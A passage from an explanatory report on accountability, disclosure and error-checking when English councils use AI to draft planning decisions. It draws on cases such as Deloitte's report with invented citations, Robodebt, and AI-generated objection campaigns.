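The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can examine how a council made a decision, which an inspector seldom needs to do. But the Ombudsman's *Essex County Council (25 010 580)* explains that it cannot question the outcome if there was no fault in how the council made the decision. Failing to check an AI draft against the current plan is a fault of this kind, so the Ombudsman could act on it. The likely remedies are modest. In the Ombudsman's *Cumberland Council (25 005 984)* (2026), a case about adult care, the council had failed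 to document its decisions properly and agreed to apologise, make a payment, issue guidance and train staff. A council can ignore such recommendations, though the Ombudsman may then publish a further report. The MJ's *Ombudsman issues 'rare' second report criticising council* describes a case where this happened to the Isles of Scilly.

Auditors and parliamentary committees could notice a fault that affects many councils at once. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that government departments had published only 33 entries on the national register of algorithmic tools by January. In the same year, Australia's audit office rated the country's tax office's arrangements for AI "partly effective" and found that most of the AI models in use there lacked a completed data ethics assessment. Both reports dealt with whether agencies had followed procedures. Auditors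 and committees would not normally learn about a three-metre limit in one council's policy store, but they could ask the ministry how often PlanAssist supports a decision that turns out to be wrong.

A council's scrutiny committee can call in the head of planning and ask how officers use the tool, but it can't reverse a refusal. Councillors no longer decide householder cases, so this questioning may be their main way of influencing those decisions.

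A professional body can end a member's career, but planning officers don't have to join one. RICS makes its members responsible for verifying AI-assisted work, so a surveyor can't use an AI error as a defence. The planners' institute could apply its own code's duty of care and diligence in the same way.

### A report with invented references

The best-documented failure of this kind in government comes from welfare policy. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind its penalties for job seekers was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the official procurement notice that CFO Dive cites, or roughly US$290,000 (Paoli 2025, in Fortune).

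Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Terry Carney, another legal scholar, under a false title and in support of a point about software design, although the article was about the conditions placed on welfare. Paoli adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

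The employment department had approved AI for analysing computer code. Deloitte told the finance ministry on 2 September that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and a spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000.

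Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the case but stood by its findings. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The department insisted that the substance stood. The published letters don't show that AI wrote the recommendations, so the critic's claim goes beyond the evidence. But the errors were more serious than "formatting" suggests, because citing a non-existent paper gives a claim no support. Correcting the footnote helps only if somebody checks that the new source supports the same claim.

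Deloitte missed the errors in its checks, and the department missed them when it accepted the report. An outsider who knew the literature caught them. In a planning case, the outsider is usually the applicant's agent or a determined neighbour, who may know the street well but not the history of the local plan.

Similar cases have followed. Fortune (2025) reported allegations of fabricated research in a million-dollar report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian government. Rest of World reported that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publication, because the draft cited nonexistent research. The minister thought unverified AI citations were the most plausible explanation and promised consequences for those who had drafted and checked the document.

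According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. A judge can make that finding without knowing whether AI was involved.

No confirmed case of invented citations seems to have come to light in a planning authority's own report or an official environmental review. The problem may be rare there, or few people may look up the footnotes. An older American case that did not involve AI suggests how a court might respond. In *Western Watersheds Project et al v. Bureau of Land Management*, the agency's environmental assessment did not cite the studies behind its findings on sage grouse and pygmy rabbits. The court found this unlawful but mostly harmless and ordered the agency to publish the missing citations. An agency that had invented its citations couldn't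 comply with such an order, because it would have no studies to list. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, notes that US law requires agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects, and it would be difficult to show that a non-existent study was part of one.

Courts have far more experience of invented citations in lawyers' work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, count more than 1,000 court filings that contain them. In the English case *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a housing claim against a London council, the claimant's barrister cited five cases that didn't exist, and the council's lawyers couldn't find them. The High Court referred the barrister to the profession's regulator.

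Litigation catches such errors quite well because each side has a reason to check the other's sources, but a householder application has no opposing lawyer. A database kept by Charlotin records that in January 2026 a federal court in Georgia penalised a lawyer by ordering them to file a sworn statement with every document that they had personally checked all the citations and quotations. This might transfer to planning, where an officer could sign a similar statement about the policies in a report. It would take a few minutes and make it much harder to blame the software later.

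### Robodebt and the limits of winning an appeal

Deloitte's report incorrectly summarised *Amato*, the court case that helped to end Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than generative AI, and it shows that a system doesn't have to be sophisticated to do great harm.

From 2015 to 2019, the scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, had a yearly income of A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have been earning while on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

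Several checks found the fault without stopping the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, the scholar whose article Deloitte later misnamed, ruled as a member of the welfare appeals tribunal that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against that ruling or others like it. Decisions at that level were not normally published, so other people with the same kind of debt didn't hear of them. The national ombudsman investigated in the same year and recommended improvements without finding the scheme unlawful. A royal commission later concluded that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato took a test case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was not valid. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 debts.

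Planning appeals have the advantage that the Inspectorate publishes its decisions, but inspectors explain why an extension is acceptable, not why the council's software produced a different result. Suppose the three-metre limit leads to 12 wrong refusals in a year, and four of the applicants appeal. Four inspectors might each allow one appeal without knowing about the others, while the eight people who didn't appeal build something smaller or nothing. The council would have to look for the common cause itself. It could do this with little work by comparing the policy versions in the audit trail every time it loses an appeal, and reopening the other refusals that relied on the same version.

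### Are residents told?

The couple can't complain about an AI draft if they don't know there was one. In MHCLG Digital's article about PlanAssist, the section on what the tool means for residents says decisions will be faster and more consistent, but doesn't mention telling applicants when an officer has used it. In December 2025 a planning agent asked Barnet, later one of the first test councils, whether it would notify applicants. The council's information log, *AI in Planning*, lists a response with some parts exempt from release.

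Councils that disclose their use of AI often do so in a privacy notice, which few applicants read closely. The City of Doncaster Council's *Planning Service Privacy Notice* does this quite well. It explains that AI tools summarise plans and public comments and point out possible omissions, that they don't make detailed assessments, and that an officer always checks the results. Rother, in Sussex, discloses in its *Privacy Notice for Planning* (2026) a pilot in which a tool from the company Valon helps check whether applications are complete. The notice is confusing about data. It describes the pilot as under way but says the council will agree on a retention schedule before it starts, and it states both that Valon stores the data for the length of the pilot and that it does not retain the data.

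A council's privacy notice describes its general practice, so the couple can't learn from it whether AI drafted the report on their own house. They can ask for their personal data and for environmental information, within the limits of data protection law and the exemptions, but the answer may be inconclusive. When somebody asked Wokingham Borough Council for its policies on AI in planning and for details of any trials, it replied that its planning service held none of the data. The service may not use AI, or its officers may use ordinary chatbots and keep no records.

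Councils often ask applicants to disclose more about their use of AI than the councils commit to disclosing about their own. Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asks applicants and objectors to say which tool they used, what for, and what they checked. It warns that failing to disclose significant use may affect how officers assess a submission. It assures residents that an officer will make every decision, but doesn't promise that the officer's report will name any AI tool used. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* also asks for a declaration where AI has played a material part, and leaves responsibility with the applicant or agent.

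A council that uses AI to summarise comments could show each person the summary on its online form and let them amend it before they submit the comment. People know best what they meant, so they could correct a bad summary at that stage. The form would also tell them that AI was involved, without a separate notice.

### Objections in minutes

Residents can now also use AI to object to planning proposals. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes two British services that write objections, Objector for £45 and PlanningObjection.com for £99. Objector's co-founder, Hannah George, says it "levels the playing field" for people who can't afford a planning consultant. Her argument is serious because the people who take part in planning without such help are not typical of their communities. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*,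 cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbours.

The volume of objections is a problem for councils. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester in 2025. An officer would need about 53 hours to read them at two minutes each. Longwall's opinion blog *How AI is slowing down the planning system* points out that officers must read and record even worthless comments.

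In principle, the number of objections shouldn't affect the decision, because a thousand copies of a complaint about traffic raise only one issue. But a council can miss the single letter about a covered well among them, and may be tempted to let software summarise everything. One model would then be condensing text that another had padded out. Because the Inspectorate insists on original documents, an inspector could still notice the letter on appeal, but only if the council refuses the application.

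Invented evidence is a bigger danger than padding. Sebastian Charles of Aardvark Planning Law said his firm had seen AI-generated objections that cited earlier cases and appeal decisions that did not exist, according to Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn*. An officer who trusted such an objection might refuse a good extension to be consistent with an invented decision. The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* unusually address the AI systems directly, instructing them to use only verifiable sources, such as national policy and legislation. This takes little effort and may help, but no platform has to comply. PlanAssist could do more by looking up every appeal decision an objector cites and flagging any it can't find for the officer.

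It is also hard to know whether a real person sent a comment. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. Planning Magazine reports that journalists, campaigners and officials concluded that an AI platform may have helped to generate them. Government Technology reports that CiviClick, the company that ran the campaign, told a trade publication it had contacted more than half a million people. That would mean about 4% responded, which is possible. The regulator's cybersecurity team asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised their messages. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* describes calls for an official investigation. A council could routinely ask a random sample of commenters to confirm their messages,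 before anyone knows which side the comments favour.

Peters reports that some councils are considering word limits or asking people to explain their concerns aloud. A word limit treats everyone alike and forces objectors, or their software, to choose the best points. Requiring people to speak would be unfair to those who struggle with spoken English, some of whom benefit most from an AI draft.

### Should the officer's report say that AI helped?

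Accountability requires disclosure in each case, because nobody can question an AI draft they don't know about. Without disclosure, the couple may first learn that the council used AI from the appeal papers, where the Inspectorate requires the council to declare it. A neighbour who opposes an approved extension may never find out, because an approval doesn't normally lead to an appeal. Someone who knows that software chose the policies also has a reason to check whether it missed any.

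Disclosing the use of AI may invite needless challenges. Some applicants who are refused permission will take the word "AI" as proof that nobody considered their case, and they can also use a model to write the complaint. Councils already report more complaints and information requests, and Peters cites Telford and Wrekin, where requests rose 6% in a year to 1,338. Officers might respond by avoiding useful tools or by using them without admitting it.

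That worry is reasonable but probably overstated for appeals and court claims. Using AI is not in itself a legal error, and an inspector will decide on the merits of the extension whoever drafted the report. A court claim costs money, and a judge can reject a hopeless one at the start. The extra work would come mainly from complaints and information requests. If a report says only "AI assisted with this report", the council will have to answer questions about what the AI did one by one. It can answer most of them in advance by writing "AI searched the policies and drafted the site description; the officer visited the site and wrote the assessment".

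Disclosure would be most useful before the decision. If the council published a list of the policies the tool had found, with the date of each plan, while the application was still open, the couple or their architect could see that the three-metre limit came from a plan the council had replaced. They could point this out in an email, and the officer could correct it the same day. Without the list, they might have to wait 18 weeks for an inspector to reach the same conclusion.
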